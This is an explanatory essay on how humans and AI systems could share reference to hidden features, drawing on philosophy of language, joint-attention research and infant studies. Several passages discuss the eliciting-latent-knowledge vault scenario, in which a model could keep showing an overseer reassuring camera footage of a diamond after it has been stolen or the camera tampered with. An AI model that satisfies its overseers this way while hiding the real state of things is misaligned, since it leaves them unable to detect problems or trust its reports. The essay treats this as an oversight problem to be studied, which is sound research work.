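# Shared reference to hidden features between humans and AI systems

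## What does it mean for two parties to share reference to something hidden?

Two parties share reference when they refer to the same thing and each can rely on the other doing so. Two people talking about a dog in front of them do this easily, because each sees the dog and sees the other looking at it. Sharing reference is harder when the topic is a hidden feature, meaning an object, property or event that at least one of the parties cannot observe. People still manage it when they discuss a friend's toothache or last winter's weather. It could be harder with an AI system than with a human listener, because the system may receive data that no human sense registers, and its training may have produced categories that no human vocabulary matches.

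### Basic terms

Reference is the relation between a word, gesture or thought and the thing it is about, which is called the referent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes proper names as the standard example: a climber who says "Everest" refers to the mountain. It also counts "I", "here", "now" and "that" as referring expressions, but suggests that not all words refer.

Linguists call "this", "that", "here" and "there" demonstratives. What they refer to depends on the situation, so the "that" in "I'll take that" can be a loaf in a bakery or a coat in a clothes shop. According to *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction* (Diessel and Coventry, 2020), probably every language has such words, and speakers often combine them with pointing or a look. Children use them early. In recordings of 20 children under 25 months who were learning English, Dutch, Hebrew or Japanese,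 demonstratives made up about 6 to 8 percent of the words they spoke.

Ostension is making clear what one means by showing it, as in pointing or holding something up. *The Social Brain Is Not Enough* gives the example of a diner who catches a waiter's eye and lifts an empty wine bottle. The waiter understands that the diner wants another bottle, even though the diner is holding up a different one.

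Joint attention occurs when two parties attend to the same thing and both are aware that they do. Two strangers who happen to glance at the same departure board enter joint attention once one catches the other's eye and groans about the delay. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, holds to this strict sense and distinguishes it from gaze following, in which one individual merely looks where another is looking. *Developmental Trajectories and Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention* notes that researchers often use the term more broadly, for several behaviours.

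Researchers disagree about how to analyse the mutual awareness. *The Nature of Joint Attention* (Battich, 2021) describes one account on which it is an endless series: I am aware that you are aware that I am aware, and so on. Critics find that implausible for infants, who seem to begin joint attention before eighteen months. Battich also points out that joint attention does not require sight. In 1887 Anne Sullivan spelled "water" into one hand of seven-year-old Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, while water ran over the other, and Keller understood what the word meant. Sullivan and Keller did, however, share the sense of touch.

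A latent variable is a quantity in a model of the world that someone infers from observations and does not observe. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, finds the idea in everyday remarks, as when a manager calls a worker "efficient". Nobody sees efficiency itself; the manager sees finished jobs and infers it. One common formal definition says that a latent variable accounts for the whole association between the observed ones. If η is the latent variable and Y₁ to Yₖ are the observations, then

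P(Y₁, …, Yₖ | η) = P(Y₁ | η) × … × P(Yₖ | η).

Once the latent variable η is fixed, learning one observation doesn't help predict another. Some textbooks define latent variables as variables that can never be measured. Bollen objects that this definition assumes we know what future instruments will be able to measure.

A variable can also be latent for one party and observable for another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the variables that feed directly into a party's decision as observable for that party, and all others as latent for it. The paper uses Neptune as a historical example. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position.

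An overseer is the person or group that trains, questions or checks an AI model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, front-line doctors use the marks to reach a diagnosis, and an overseer, a senior radiologist, audits the decisions.

### Referring, knowing, and knowing that the other means the same

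A person can refer to a feature while knowing very little about it. In Friedl and colleagues' framework, someone asking a question points to a variable and requests its value, and someone answering reports a value. Someone who asks whether the sun shone at a weather station yesterday refers to the sunshine without knowing whether there was any. A person can also know a value without knowing which variable it belongs to, as when a visitor to a power plant reads 0.7 off a dial without knowing what the dial measures.

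Two parties can mean the same feature without knowing that they do, as an example published by the philosopher Brian Loar in 1976 shows. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. A television is showing an interview with the same man, but neither of them realizes it is him. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Jones has the right man in mind but has still misunderstood Smith, which becomes clear when he asks whether Smith knows this from what the man reads on the train.

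Loar concluded that the way each party thinks of the referent is part of what they communicate, and many philosophers since have held that speaker and hearer must think of it in similar ways. *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* rejects this. It argues that the hearer must know that both are ascribing the same property to the same object. Jones does not know this, because he picked the right person by luck. If the man on television had been somebody else, Jones would have picked the wrong person. The article contrasts this with a case in which communication succeeds. Lauben sees a man in danger on a security video and texts a warning to the man's number. The man is Lingens, who has seen the video too but failed to recognise himself. Lingens still understands that the warning is about him, although he and Lauben think of him quite differently.

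The choice between these accounts matters for AI because a person and a machine may rarely think of anything in similar ways. Requiring similarity could therefore rule out shared reference between them, whereas requiring knowledge leaves it possible, as long as something other than luck connects what the two parties mean.

Even infants seem to want to be understood, as well as to get what they asked for. Tomasello describes experiments in which an infant asks for a toy horse and the adult hands it over while saying, in effect, "You want the cow? Sorry, I only have the horse." Infants quite often repeat the request even though they already have the horse.

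### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates it. The overseer sees only a camera image and the sensor readings.

The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show if the system carried those actions out. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve. Many of the action sequences are too intricate for anyone to follow, so a picture of a diamond on its pedestal could come from a safe diamond, a replica, or a camera a thief has tampered with.

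Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor able to forecast what a tampered camera will show must somehow represent the tampering. If so, the model may track where the diamond really is while the overseer sees only a reassuring picture. The natural remedy is to ask the model, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They devised the vault example to study how to train a model to answer honestly. An earlier problem is whether the overseer's word "diamond" refers to anything in the model. The overseer may think in terms of one variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor may have no such variable, and may instead record what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. In that simple case, one could work out the overseer's variable by searching the points for the diamond.

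### Four ways of being hidden

The simplest way for a thing to be hidden is to be behind something. *Skilled we-intentionality* gives the example of two people gathering fruit. One points at what looks to the other like a patch of leaves, and the other understands that there are berries behind it. A diamond behind a false screen is hidden from the overseer in the same way, and the overseer could at least point towards it.

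Pointing is less helpful when the thing is absent. The diner's full bottle may be in the cellar, and a stolen diamond may be in another country. Referring to something absent or out of sight is called displaced reference, and the speaker has to rely on words or on a stand-in such as the empty bottle.

A feature may also lie beyond one party's senses. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that carries a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and returns a cloud of points. The human and the AI both receive both feeds directly. The human sees the raw LiDAR points on a screen but cannot interpret them, while the AI may infer from them the size and shape of an object ahead. Software that turned the points into a picture might overcome much of the human's limitation, as the telescope did for Galle.

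Better instruments do not help when one party lacks the concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give an example from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. They could see the whole board, but Hewitt and colleagues suggest that they missed a general pattern in the position, one for which human players had no concept. People can sometimes learn such concepts. In chess research cited in the paper, researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

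Either side may lack a concept that the other has. When an overseer asks about the diamond, the human is naming something that the model may track, and they share reference only if the model contains something that corresponds to the human's word. When a model represents a pattern like the one behind move 37, the human has no word for it and would have to learn the concept before using one. Hewitt and colleagues also caution against trusting apparent matches. Researchers once found a unit in a neural network whose activity followed the positive or negative tone of a text, and called it the "sentiment neuron". What the unit tracks probably overlaps with human sentiment but also differs from it in ways that are easy to miss because the label is familiar.

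### Six provisional conditions

Research on human communication suggests six conditions that two parties might have to meet.

1. Causal contact: the feature affects each party, directly or through instruments or other speakers. Astronomers had this kind of contact with Neptune before anyone had identified it through a telescope, because the planet disturbed the orbit of Uranus.
2. Attention-directing: each party can direct the other to the feature and check where the other is attending. A birdwatcher who points into a tree and then glances at a friend's eyes is doing both.
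3. Common categories: both parties divide the world so that the same candidate referents are available to them. A chess teacher who says "look at that", meaning a threat that spans several pieces, will not get through to a pupil who sees only separate pieces.
4. Communicative intention: one party means to direct the other to something, and the other recognises this. *Meaning in great ape communication* traces the idea to the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom a speaker must intend both a response and the hearer's recognition of that intention.
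5. Common ground: the parties can draw on what both know and know that they both know. The fruit gatherers both know what they came for, which makes berries a likelier referent than leaves.
6. Repair: a misunderstanding shows itself, and the parties can correct it. Jones's question about the man's reading on the train brings the mistake into the open, and Smith's reply clears it up.

The list is provisional, and evidence from infants, apes and AI models will have to show whether shared reference needs every condition on it. The conditions also overlap, since joint attention in the strict sense already includes a little common ground. Some may be easier to meet than they appear. *Skilled we-intentionality* argues that the companion sees at once what the pointing is about, without a chain of reasoning about the other person's intentions. Repair may be a large part of shared reference if *This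 and That Revisited* (Peeters and Özyürek, 2016) is right to favour the view that referring is a joint effort, in which speaker and addressee work towards agreement on how to think of a thing and what to call it.

### Why an overseer should care

A question about safety gets a useful answer only if both parties take it to be about the same thing. Gaube and colleagues hold that an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise when action is needed, and for a hidden feature that understanding may have to come from the model's answers. Suppose the overseer asks whether the diamond is in place, but in the model the word "diamond" is attached to the diamond-shaped patch in the camera image. On an ordinary day both the stone and the patch are there, so the answer is "yes" and the overseer is as lucky as Jones. If a thief swaps the stone for a replica, the answer is still "yes",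 which is true of the image but not of the diamond. Friedl and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that developers and model have the same variables and a common language for naming them. They acknowledge that without this assumption it is hard even to define an honest answer, because the question may be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the model.

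## Why does pointing at a thing not settle what is meant?

An overseer who doubts that a model means the diamond by "diamond" might try to settle the matter by showing it one. Parents and travellers do this when they point at a thing and say its name, which philosophers call ostensive definition. The method usually works between people, but pointing gives only a direction, and an object, its parts, its colour and its location all lie in that direction.

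### Wittgenstein on ostensive definition

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagined a speaker who points at two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." He considered this a perfectly exact definition of the number, but a listener who does not know what the speaker wants to name may think "two" is the name of that particular group of nuts. If the speaker does want to name the group, the listener may take the name for a numeral. Someone could also mistake a person's name for the name of a colour or a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concluded that listeners can interpret any ostensive definition, meaning one given by pointing, in various ways.

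The speaker could say "This number is called 'two'" instead. That helps a listener who already understands "number", but someone had to explain that word using other words, which a listener could also misunderstand. Wittgenstein still thought that definitions work when the listener already knows what kind of word is being explained. A person who knows that the speaker is explaining a colour word can learn "sepia" from one sample. Likewise, "This is the king" tells someone how to use a chess piece only if that person already knows the rules, or at least what a piece in a game is.

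A listener may try to guess whether a speaker is pointing at a thing's shape or its colour, but the finger can do the same thing both times, and Wittgenstein asked what the difference consists in. People say that they concentrated on the colour, but they do this in many ways, such as covering the outline with a hand or trying to remember where they saw that shade before. Pointing at the colour does not amount to any one of these. Even if a speaker's eyes always follow the outline when he defines "circle", and the listener notices this and has the same sensations, the listener could still go on to apply the word to something else. How people have taken a definition shows in how they later use the word, for example in what they point to when someone asks for a circle.

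Very young children cannot yet ask what a thing is called, so Wittgenstein treated their case separately. In his example, a teacher points at a building stone and says "slab" while training the child to respond to the word. With different training, the same pointing would have led the child to understand the word quite differently. If that holds for AI models too, what a model learns from a labelled picture of a diamond depends on the rest of its training.

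### One gesture with four meanings

Suppose a traveller and a potter have no language in common. The potter points at a blue jug on a windowsill, his finger in line with the handle, and says "tarn". He could mean the jug, its colour, its handle or the spot on the sill. To find out which, the traveller can change one thing at a time, ask "Tarn?" and see whether he agrees.

| Possible meaning of "tarn" | Answers that would exclude it |
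|---|---|
| Blue | He agrees for a white jug, or disagrees for a blue plate |
| Handle | He agrees for a jug made without a handle, or disagrees for a loose handle |
| The spot on the sill | He agrees for the jug after she moves it to the floor, or disagrees for a bowl she puts in its place |
| Jug | He disagrees for a white jug standing on the floor |

These tests rely on facts outside the gesture. The traveller must recognise the potter's yes and no, and the potter must understand that she is asking about the word, not offering to buy the jug. She must also think of the right meanings to test. "Tarn" might be the potter's word for clay fired at a certain temperature. If she knows nothing about firing, she will not test for it, and if he fired all his jugs together and his plates separately, her wrong guess will look right. Shared categories matter because each side can test only for referents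 it can consider.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine asked what would remain open after every such test. His book *Word and Object* (1960) describes a linguist who studies an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. He then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations, but he also has to guess which replies mean yes and no. He repeats the speaker's remarks back to him, and the word that usually follows is probably "yes".

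Suppose the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine accepted that the two one-word sentences then match, but denied that the terms must apply to the same things. "Gavagai" could apply to short temporal stages of rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and an undetached rabbit part. The traveller's test with a loose handle would not help, because a loose handle is a detached part.

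The linguist might point first at the ears and then at the tail and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The ears and the tail are different parts, so a yes would rule out translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" if the native word used for "same" does mean "same". But the linguist has to translate that word too, and he could take it to mean "belongs to the same animal as", in which case a yes fits "undetached rabbit part" as well. Quine argued that adjusting the translations of other words in this way can keep rival translations consistent with everything the speaker is disposed to say.

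In practice, linguists choose "rabbit" as the translation. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes the maxim Quine thought they were following, that a short expression probably refers to an enduring, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. Quine granted that the maxim was psychologically plausible but held that the choice had no objective basis.

The rival translations are harmless for most purposes, because they all apply exactly when a rabbit is there. Quine also remarked that the linguist's method matches two people's sensory stimulation, which can stay the same when a counterfeit replaces the rabbit. This matters more for an overseer, because two parties could agree in every test they have run and still mean different things, as the overseer and the model might by "diamond".

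### Naming a sample as one kind of thing

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discussed a related difficulty for theories on which causal contact fixes what a word refers to. Suppose someone points at a horse and introduces "horse" as the name of its kind. The animal is also a mammal, a vertebrate and perhaps a pet, so the speaker is in causal contact with a member of all these kinds. Something else must make the word refer to horses rather than mammals. Sterelny called this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the speaker names the animal as a horse or as something else. The problem also arises when naming individuals. A person who names a cat sees only part of its surface for a short time, but the name refers to the whole cat throughout its life.

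Devitt and Sterelny proposed that the person introducing the name must also have some description in mind, such as "animal". Critics answer that people can name things they are badly mistaken about. If the first person to name kangaroos had taken them for machines, the name would arguably still have referred to kangaroos. Some critics conclude that causal contact can fix reference and that the qua problem is an illusion. Even if they are right about what the word refers to, a bystander who watched someone name the horse would still have to work out whether to apply the word to a cow, so causal contact alone does not give the bystander and the namer shared reference.

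### What the two parties would have to share

Quine himself thought that nobody could learn a word by pointing without some prior sense of which things are alike, and that part of this sense is innate. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors later gave the idea a geometrical form in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). Colours, for example, are points in a space whose dimensions include hue and brightness, and the closer two points are, the more similar the colours. Suppose a learner has one typical sample for each colour word, p₁ to pₙ. The learner can name a new colour x by choosing the word whose sample pᵢ has the smallest distance d(x, pᵢ), so a few samples are enough to divide the whole space. But if two learners weight brightness differently, they will draw different boundaries from the same samples. This reply to the problem of pointing depends on both parties measuring similarity in roughly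 the same way.

Other philosophers appeal to sortal concepts, which determine what counts as one thing of a kind and when something is the same one as before. "Jug" expresses a sortal concept, while "blue" and "clay" do not. A potter who says "this jug" rules out the handle and the colour, just as saying "this number" helps in Wittgenstein's example of the nuts. But this works only if the speaker and listener already share the sortal and ways of counting and identifying things, which Quine's linguist could not establish by pointing alone.

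In essays of the 1980s and 1990s, Donald Davidson looked for an answer in how the two parties interact. A child learns to say "table" when tables are present, but patterns of light on the child's retina also cause the response, so we need a reason to think the child is responding to tables. Davidson's reason was that a second person responds to tables too, and the two respond to each other's responses. Lines drawn from each of them towards the cause cross at the table. He called this triangulation. It assumes two creatures that find roughly the same things similar and can notice patterns in each other's behaviour. Triangulation helps settle how far away the cause is, but it does less to settle how much of the cause the word covers, because a rabbit and its undetached parts are in the same place.

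In the vault, the distance of the cause matters a great deal, because the diamond, the camera and the picture on the screen are links in one causal chain. If the overseer and the model both receive only the picture, the cause their responses share may be the picture rather than the diamond. A scale under the pedestal would give them a second source of evidence about the diamond, and so some reason to think they are both responding to the diamond itself.

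David Lewis argued in the 1980s that the world also helps determine what words mean. In his view, some properties are more natural than others because they mark real divisions between things, and this makes them more eligible to be the meanings of words. All the potter's blue samples fit the property of being blue until the year 2100 and green afterwards, but on Lewis's account "blue" still means blue because blue is the more natural property. This does not require the speaker and listener to have similar minds, only to share a world whose divisions do not depend on either of them. But it does not help a listener who cannot tell which properties are natural. Many human categories are also not especially natural. What counts as "safe", for example, depends on what people care about, so it is a less natural category than "diamond", which is a crystal form of carbon.

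### How "this" and "that" get their referents

Wittgenstein denied that "this" is a name. People can still use a tool's name after the tool has broken, but they can use "this" only when something is present for it to refer to.

David Kaplan's influential "Demonstratives", which circulated from 1977 and was published in 1989, distinguishes a word's character, the rule that determines its referent on each occasion, from its content, which is what it contributes on that occasion. The character of "I" picks out whoever is speaking. "That" needs something more, and Kaplan at first held that a demonstration, typically a pointing gesture, supplies it. In one of his examples, without looking, a speaker points behind himself to where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that it shows one of the greatest philosophers of the century. But someone has replaced it with a picture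 of Spiro Agnew, an American vice president. Kaplan judged that the speaker had said something about the picture of Agnew.

In "Afterthoughts" (1989) Kaplan changed his mind about gestures and held that the speaker's directing intention fixes the referent, at least when the speaker perceives it. This is the intention to point at the thing he is focusing on, and the gesture only makes it public. That would explain how a speaker can mean the colour one moment and the jug the next without moving his finger. But a listener cannot see an intention. Marga Reimer objected in the early 1990s with the case of someone who picks up an officemate's keys by mistake and says "These are mine". The speaker had his own keys in mind, yet he seems to have said something false about the keys in his hand. Intention and gesture usually agree, because people look at what they point at. When the speaker can't see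 the referent, as with the picture of Carnap, they can differ without anyone noticing.

John Campbell argued in *Reference and Consciousness* (2002) that a person knows what a demonstrative refers to by consciously attending to the object. Suppose someone says "that man" in a crowded station. The listener does not know who the speaker means until the man stands out from the crowd. The listener can then check claims about the man or walk over to him. Campbell denied that this requires a sortal, a concept of what kind of thing the object is, since people can attend to a thing while wondering what kind of thing it is. If he is right, an overseer and a model could share a demonstrative in the full sense only if the model had conscious attention, and there is no agreed test for that.

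Neither account applies directly to a thing that nobody present can perceive, but people use demonstratives for such things all the time. Quine used the term "deferred ostension" for pointing at one thing to indicate another, as when someone points at a fuel gauge to show that there is petrol in the tank. A shopper who points at an empty shelf and asks "When will you have that again?" means the bread that was there yesterday. The listener has to follow the finger to the shelf and then infer the bread, which requires both people to know what the shop keeps there. A carpenter who points at the same shelf and says "That needs replacing" means the shelf. An overseer who points at the vault's camera image and asks about "that diamond" is also relying on deferred ostension, and the model may connect the words only to the image.

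### What the choice of demonstrative tells a listener

The choice between "this" and "that" narrows down what a speaker could be pointing at, and experiments have begun to show how. In *Spatial communication systems across languages reflect universal action constraints*, Coventry, Gudde and colleagues (2023) tested 874 speakers of 29 languages. Each participant sat at a table 325 cm long and believed the study was about memory for object positions. An experimenter put a coloured shape on one of six spots, and the participant pointed at it and described it with a demonstrative, as in "this black cross". The participant could reach the spots at 25 and 50 cm, but nobody could reach those at 150 and 175 cm. The experimenter sat either beside the participant or opposite, and could reach the spots at 275 and 300 cm from the opposite seat.

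In every language tested, speakers used one word, the counterpart of "this", mainly for things within reach and another mainly for things beyond it. Of all uses of the near word, 74 percent were for the two nearest spots, 18 percent for the middle pair and 8 percent for the farthest. Coventry and colleagues interpret the steep drop as a sign that the words mark whether a speaker can act on a thing. The experiment did not separate reach from distance, since no object lay between 50 and 150 cm. In earlier work that did separate them, English speakers who extended their reach with a tool also extended their use of "this" to the end of the tool.

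Where the experimenter sat affected speakers' choice of word in only eight of the 29 languages, and the effects were small. In five of the eight, including Japanese and Korean, the effect appeared when the experimenter could reach the object and the speaker could not. In every language, speakers also differed in the words they chose, so "this" gives a listener only a probable clue to what the speaker means.

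Coventry and colleagues kept attention constant in their experiment. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez varied it in *Demonstratives as attention tools* (2024), a study of speakers of ten languages. In the online task, described in *Words like ‘this’ and ‘that’ act as attention tools across languages* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2024), participants saw pictures of a speaker who wanted an object from a listener across a long table, and they completed the request "Now I need …" with a demonstrative. The listener was looking either at the intended object or at one of four others, some closer and some farther away.

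The participants' choice of demonstrative depended on where the listener was looking as well as on where the object was. Speakers sometimes used the near word to mean "the one close to me", but they also used it to mean "the one we are both looking at" or to direct the listener's attention back towards themselves. Speakers of languages with three demonstratives used the middle one, such as Spanish "ese", for an object that both people were already attending to. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez conclude from computational models that the listener's attention is part of what the words conventionally mean, and that reasoning about the speaker's intentions strengthens the effect. Speakers were largely unaware of the role of attention and reported that the words were mainly about space.

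Languages differ in how they use demonstratives, words like "this" and "that". Rubio-Fernandez (2022) found that Japanese and Spanish speakers switched between their near and far demonstratives depending on whether the listener was looking closer or farther than the referent, while Turkish speakers used their middle one to correct the listener's attention. Khasi, a language of north-eastern India, has a demonstrative that marks a referent as invisible, according to *Interpreting Estonian Demonstratives*.

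From these distinctions, a listener can work out roughly where to look, but not whether the speaker means the jug, its handle or its colour. The distinctions also rely on each person having a body that the other can take into account, and a model that communicates only through text has no physical reach or gaze. It may still have learned something about how the words work from written examples, and researchers can test whether it has.

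### How mutual must attention be?

Diessel and Coventry suggest that demonstratives have a special place in language because people use them to create and steer joint attention. Researchers disagree about how much each party has to know about the other's attention. Suppose a jug stood on the potter's shelf in the morning and a bowl in the afternoon, and both are now gone. The potter points at the empty shelf and asks his apprentice, "Where did that go?" She saw both. If she thinks he saw only the jug, she will take "that" to mean the jug. But perhaps he saw the bowl too and wrongly believes that she noticed him looking at it. Then he means the bowl and expects her to understand. To be certain, she would have to know what he thinks she knows about what he saw, and it is hard to say how many more layers of such knowledge she would need.

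Philosophers who accept an endless series of mutual awareness treat joint attention as a case of common knowledge. Let p be the fact that A and B are both looking at the jug, and let K_A and K_B stand for "A knows that" and "B knows that". Common knowledge of p then requires

K_A p, K_B p, K_A K_B p, K_B K_A p, K_A K_B K_A p, …

and so on without end. Besides asking too much of infants, the series may describe the wrong thing. Laing (2026), in *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, imagines John and Jane in a lecture theatre. John watches a spaniel outside, and Jane secretly watches both the dog and John. John notices and secretly watches her watching him, Jane notices that, and so it continues. They climb higher and higher up the series without ever attending to the dog together. In a second version Jane catches John's eye, he nods towards the dog and they smile at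 each other, and now they do attend together.

Campbell treats the relation between two such people as basic and not open to further analysis. Critics find this uninformative because it does not explain what was missing in the first version. Malinda Carpenter and Kristin Liebal think the missing part is communication, in which the two exchange a look that conveys something like "Isn't that great?" Laing objects that one-year-olds could hardly manage this if understanding the look means recognising that the other person intends one to recognise an intention. The limited evidence suggests that children learn to attribute beliefs about beliefs only at around six.

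Laing's own proposal is based on eye contact, which he compares to a handshake. Neither person can do it alone. While it lasts, each person's attention holds the other's, so neither has to infer that the other is aware. He is not convinced that joint attention also needs an emotional bond, and gives the example of two security guards watching a shoplifter together on CCTV.

The disagreement may be partly about words. *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge* (Siposova and Carpenter, 2019) distinguishes four levels of social attention, all of which researchers have called joint attention. In monitoring attention, only one person keeps track of what the other is attending to. In common attention, both do. In mutual attention, each also relates to the other directly, as a partner rather than someone to observe. In shared attention, they also communicate about what they are attending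 to, for instance with a look.

The highest level has practical consequences. Siposova's *Attending and knowing together* describes two studies in which children aged five to seven had to decide whether to cooperate with a partner or play alone. If the partner made communicative eye contact while they were deciding, the children expected her to cooperate and protested when she did not. A non-communicative look did not commit her in the same way.

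By contrast, fifteen studies listed in *Detecting joint attention events in mother-infant dyads* counted any moment when two people attended to the same thing as joint attention, even if they didn't look at each other. John and Jane's secret watching would count. *Taking the mystery away from shared intentionality* accepts that jointness comes in degrees but denies that people need many layers of thoughts about each other's thoughts to achieve it.

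A puzzle from computer science also suggests that requiring the endless series is too strict. Two generals on separate hills will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a time and needs a confirmation, and the second sends one but then needs to know that it arrived. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that no number of messages gives the generals common knowledge as long as any message might get lost. People who write letters are in the same position, yet they often understand each other well. So if typed conversation with an AI system falls short of shared reference, the reason is probably not the lack of complete common knowledge.

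Battich proposes that people often assume mutual awareness from the start rather than building it up step by step, and that we need to explain how they avoid assuming it when it is absent. When two people look at the same jug, the assumption is usually right because they have similar senses and sort things in similar ways. An overseer may make the same assumption about a model because its sentences read like a person's, without checking whether it sorts things as people do.

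## How do infants share reference to things they cannot see?

Infants begin to share reference before they can talk, so their behaviour is a good test of what shared reference requires. A twelve-month-old who looks for a toy that only an adult can see may have no word for the toy, and almost certainly has no thoughts about what the adult thinks the infant knows. Psychologists cannot ask such an infant what the adult meant, so they have to infer what the infant understood from where it looks and for how long, how its pupils change, and where it crawls or points.

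### Expecting something to be there

The youngest infants in this research were four months old. Marno, Farroni and colleagues (2015), in *Can you see what I am talking about?*, showed 30 of them videos of a woman who looked at the infant while speaking normally, speaking in reversed audio, or moving her lips silently. She then glanced to one side and disappeared, and an object appeared on that side. The infants turned to the object fastest after normal speech. In a second experiment with 30 infants, the woman sometimes glanced to the wrong side or kept looking at the infant, and the kind of speech made no reliable difference.

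Marno and colleagues conclude that infants expect speech to be about something long before they understand words. The infants' pupils were about the same size during speech, backward speech and silence, which counts against the idea that speech merely excited them. But the object was already on the screen when they turned to it, so they may have been ready to look to one side without expecting to find anything there. Normal speech also differed less clearly from silence than from backward speech, and an analysis covering all three directions of gaze showed no reliable difference between normal speech and silence.

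Hiding the place where an object ought to be is a better test of whether infants expect one. In *Infants can infer the presence of hidden objects from referential gaze information*, Csibra and Volein (2008) had 8- and 12-month-old infants watch a person look at one of two places that screens hid from the infants. When the screens were removed, there was an object either where the person had looked or in the other place. Infants of both ages looked longer at an empty place if the person had looked there, as though they had expected an object.

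Infants may look longer at a place only because someone has drawn their attention to it. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2019), in *Pupillometry reveals communication-induced object expectations in 12- but not 8-months-old infants*, raised this objection and measured pupil size instead, because pupils can widen at a surprise even when looking time stays the same. In their videos, a woman wearing a visor that hid her eyes either pointed excitedly at a small closed door or sat still. A curtain then hid her, and the door opened on a toy or an empty space. The change in brightness normally made the infants' pupils shrink. When the space was empty, the pupils of 17 twelve-month-olds shrank by about 4 percent if nobody had pointed, but by only about half a percent if the woman had. An empty space had no such effect when a red circle and a chime had drawn the infants' attention to the door.

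Seventeen eight-month-olds who watched the pointing videos showed no sign of surprise at the empty space. That conflicts with Csibra and Volein's result, although a head turn may mean more than a point to infants who do not yet point themselves. Pätzold and Liszkowski also note that the earlier experiment did not establish the effect separately at each age. The evidence for an expectation at twelve months is stronger, but the chime videos used for comparison had no person in them, and the researchers excluded 27 of the 50 infants, mostly because they did not watch enough or became fussy.

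### Going to look, and learning a word

Twelve-month-olds will also move to see what an adult sees. In *12- and 18-month-old infants follow gaze to spaces behind barriers*, Moll and Tomasello (2004) tested 39 infants with four barriers, including a wooden panel and an open drawer. An adult leaned over to look behind the barrier and said "Oh!" with an excited face. In control trials, she looked at a toy on the wall in the same way. The 18-month-olds went to look behind the barrier in an average of 3.26 of the four trials, compared with 0.26 control trials. The 12-month-olds did so less often, in an average of 0.90 trials, compared with 0.10 control trials.

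The control trials may have exaggerated the difference, because looking at the wall drew infants away from the barrier. So Moll and Tomasello ran another study with a different control, and still concluded that infants of both ages follow gaze behind barriers. But the ability is fragile at twelve months, when 17 of the 20 infants followed the adult's gaze more often to the visible toy than to the hidden ones.

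An infant who crawls around a panel can see what was behind it and check what the adult was excited about. The overseer of the vault would also like to look directly, but may have only the camera's view.

By about eighteen months, toddlers use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word means. In experiments published in the early 1990s, Dare Baldwin gave an infant one unfamiliar toy and kept another in a bucket. While the infant was looking at the first toy, the experimenter looked into the bucket and said an invented name for the toy inside. An infant who links each new word to whatever is in view would have applied the name to the first toy. When the experimenter later showed both toys and asked for the one she had named, infants of 18 and 19 months tended to choose the toy from the bucket.

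Gaze does not always determine which object infants at this age link to a new word. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review by Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021), describes an experiment in which one of two toys lit up and turned while an adult looked at one of them and named it. At 24 months, children chose the toy the adult had looked at even when the other one lit up, but at 18 months they learned the word only when the adult had looked at the toy that lit up. Gaze, like pointing, also does not show whether the word names the whole toy or only a part or property of it. Infants seem to begin with a preference that helps, since Marno and colleagues cite evidence that 12- and 19-month-olds attach new words to whole objects rather than to their most striking parts.

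### Things that only shared history picks out

Infants can use earlier events to tell which of several possible meanings an adult intends. In *Understanding Attention*, Tomasello and Haberl (2003) describe an experiment in which an adult dropped an object down a curved pipe and said, "Now, modi." If she had just dropped two other objects down the pipe, 24-month-olds took "modi" to name the new object. If she had just done two other things with the same object, they took it to name the action. The children heard the word during the same event in both cases, and took the word to name whichever part of it was new.

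Tomasello and Haberl tested whether younger infants could work out what was new to someone else. Two adults and an infant played with two unfamiliar objects. One adult then left the room, and the infant and the other adult played with a third object. The infant played with each object for the same amount of time. The first adult then came back, looked over a tray holding all three objects, said "Wow!" and asked the infant to give "it" to her. In the control condition, she stayed in the room and watched them play with the third object.

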